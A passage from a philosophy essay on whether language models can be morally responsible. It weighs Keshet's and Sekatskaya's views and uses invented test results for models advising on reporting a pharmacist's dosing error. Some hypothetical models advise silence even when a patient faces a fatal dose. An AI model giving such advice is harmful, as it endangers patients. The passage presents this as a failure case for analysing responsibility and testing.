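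Even then, many people would object that blaming a machine is pointless if it cannot suffer. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that blame might still work as corrective feedback, which is the kind of reason Schlick thought we have for blaming one another. That would give people a reason to criticise the system, but it would not show that the system deserves the criticism.

### The dispute about current models

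Keshet argues that current language models cannot be responsible because responsibility requires commitments. A person who promises to return a book understands her promise and can recognise later that she broke it. Her thoughts mean something to her. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a model's words are like that reading. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

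He adds that drawing tokens at random does not give a model authorship of its answers. This is convincing, and it agrees with what critics of libertarianism say about chance at the moment of choice. But it shows only that sampling adds no control. At temperature 0 nothing is random, and we can still ask whether the computation that scores the tokens responds to reasons.

Keshet argues that AI models lack control and responsibility even by compatibilist standards, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. Sekatskaya thinks this kind of contrast confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world the text describes, a system trained on prediction may come to do something that deserves to be called thinking. Keshet's account of training also covers only the prediction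 of human text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights according to how those answers score.

As evidence of reasons-responsiveness, Sekatskaya notes that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. She compares the model to someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel and wants an opinion. There is no fixed rule for how much of the truth to tell, so a good answer depends on what the friend needs. She asks why a system that can respond to a user's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

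One possible answer is that tracking a reason differs from being moved by it. A swindler may know which moral considerations matter to his victim and use them to win her trust without being moved by them himself. Sekatskaya also claims only that current models are weakly reasons-responsive, for which one possible case of acting on a different reason is enough. Fischer and Ravizza require more for responsibility. Sekatskaya also places current models partway along a spectrum of agency, short of full agents, because most of those available to the public act only on request and lack a lasting memory that would carry their plans and values between conversations.

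Sekatskaya is a functionalist, so she takes a mental state to be whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in a machine. Keshet replies to functionalists that a system could have the right organisation while its states meant nothing to it. No experiment on a model's answers will settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the answers would be evidence of.

Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires consciousness. Gudmunsen argues that moral agency does not require it. His reason is that people can judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious, so they can hardly be looking for consciousness. The philosopher Jen Semler argued for the same conclusion in 2025. Even if they are right, consciousness may still affect what an agent can deserve. Hakli and Mäkelä report Robert Sparrow's view that it is hard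 to hold robots responsible when they cannot suffer, because holding someone responsible requires that it at least be possible to punish them.

Hakli and Mäkelä also list capacities that people commonly attribute to adult humans and philosophers have proposed as necessary for moral agency. These include beliefs, desires, planning, setting one's own goals, self-control, empathy, recognising moral reasons, awareness of one's responsibility and making commitments to others. They don't claim that every item is necessary. In 2016 they thought many philosophers would grant robots beliefs and goal-directed action, but that most of the other capacities were more debatable. Language models now write fluently about all of these capacities, but a model's description of its own values is weak evidence that it has them, because its training data contain many similar descriptions by people who did have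 values.

### A reversed answer

One way to test whether a model responds to reasons is to vary the reasons and see how its answers change. Suppose two models advise on whether to report the pharmacist. The second wording of the question lists the same two options in the opposite order. The answers are invented, and each is the one the model gives in most of its runs.

| What the colleague did | Model A, first wording | Model A, second wording | Model B, first wording | Model B, second wording |
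|---|---|---|---|---|
| He put a box on the wrong shelf and then moved it back | Wait | Wait | Report | Wait |
| He made a dangerous dosing error | Report | Wait | Report | Wait |
| He made the same dangerous error twice | Report | Report | Report | Wait |
| He is about to give a patient a fatal dose | Report | Report | Report | Wait |

Both models reverse their recommendation on the dangerous dosing error when the order of the options changes, but the other rows show that the models differ. Model A's answers depend on the danger to patients, and the order matters only near the point where it switches from waiting to reporting. This is what a disturbed capacity to respond to danger would look like, and it resembles the manager's pattern with and without the slam. Model B recommends whichever option comes first, so in these cases it has no capacity to respond to danger that the new order could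 have disturbed.

A third model might adjust its answers to the danger under the first wording but answer "wait" to everything under the second. It has some ability to respond to danger, but not a robust one. If the model corrects itself when the user asks it to check its answer, the second wording hides the ability, and the model is like the manager recovering her thought. If it keeps recommending silence while a patient is about to die, whatever the user says, the wording leaves it unable to use the ability, like the pulse that blocks every thought of the patients until it is too late.

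Model A may merely have learned to answer "report" whenever the word "fatal" appears, which could also explain its results. A tester could describe a correct dose of an antibiotic that is fatal to bacteria and harmless to the patient. If the model recommends a report, it is reacting to the word. The tester could also describe a deadly error without using any of the usual words for danger, or invent a drug that no training text mentions. The more of these variations the model handles correctly, the stronger the evidence that it responds to the danger.

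Passing all these tests would show that danger reliably affects what the model recommends. This alone is not enough for moral responsibility, since a smoke alarm also responds reliably to danger. Ryle held that an intelligent agent applies standards to its own performance and does not merely satisfy them. So if Model A learned that the order of the options had changed its answer, it would matter whether it treated this as an error and took more care with the next question. Keshet would regard even that as the imitation of a commitment, while a functionalist might count it as the beginning of one.

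### Developers and users

People can be responsible for what a system does whether or not the system is. Keshet assigns responsibility to the system's designers, deployers and users, and to the institutions around them. Others worry about what Kasirzadeh and McGeer call a responsibility gap, in which a system makes a choice we would blame a person for, but the system is not a fitting target of blame and no human is connected closely enough to the choice to be blamed for it. Among theorists who doubt that machines can be responsible, some would keep machines out of high-stakes work. Others would accept the gap and make developers and deployers legally liable even when they are not at fault.

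Suppose the manager asks Model A about the dosing error, with the options in the second order, and it advises her to wait. If its developers knew that the order of the options could reverse its advice and sold it to hospitals without a warning, they are at fault. If the colleague who wants the error to stay hidden deliberately arranged the options that way, he is at fault much as he would be for slamming the door. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, there may be no one to blame for the bad advice. In each case the manager is still responsible for her silence, because she knew about the danger and could have questioned the model's advice.

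We can reach these judgments without deciding whether Model A is responsible. Even if it were, that alone would not excuse the others, just as the manager is not excused merely because a colleague wronged her by slamming a door. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, also consider whether humans and robots could together form a collective agent that is morally responsible. Even if a hospital formed such an agent with its software, the hospital's members would still have made particular decisions, such as whether to test the software with the options in both orders.

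How much the developers are to blame depends partly on the kind of disturbance. A developer who reverses the order of the options in a few hundred test questions will probably find a bias towards the first option, but no test can predict the random draw that produces one piece of bad advice.
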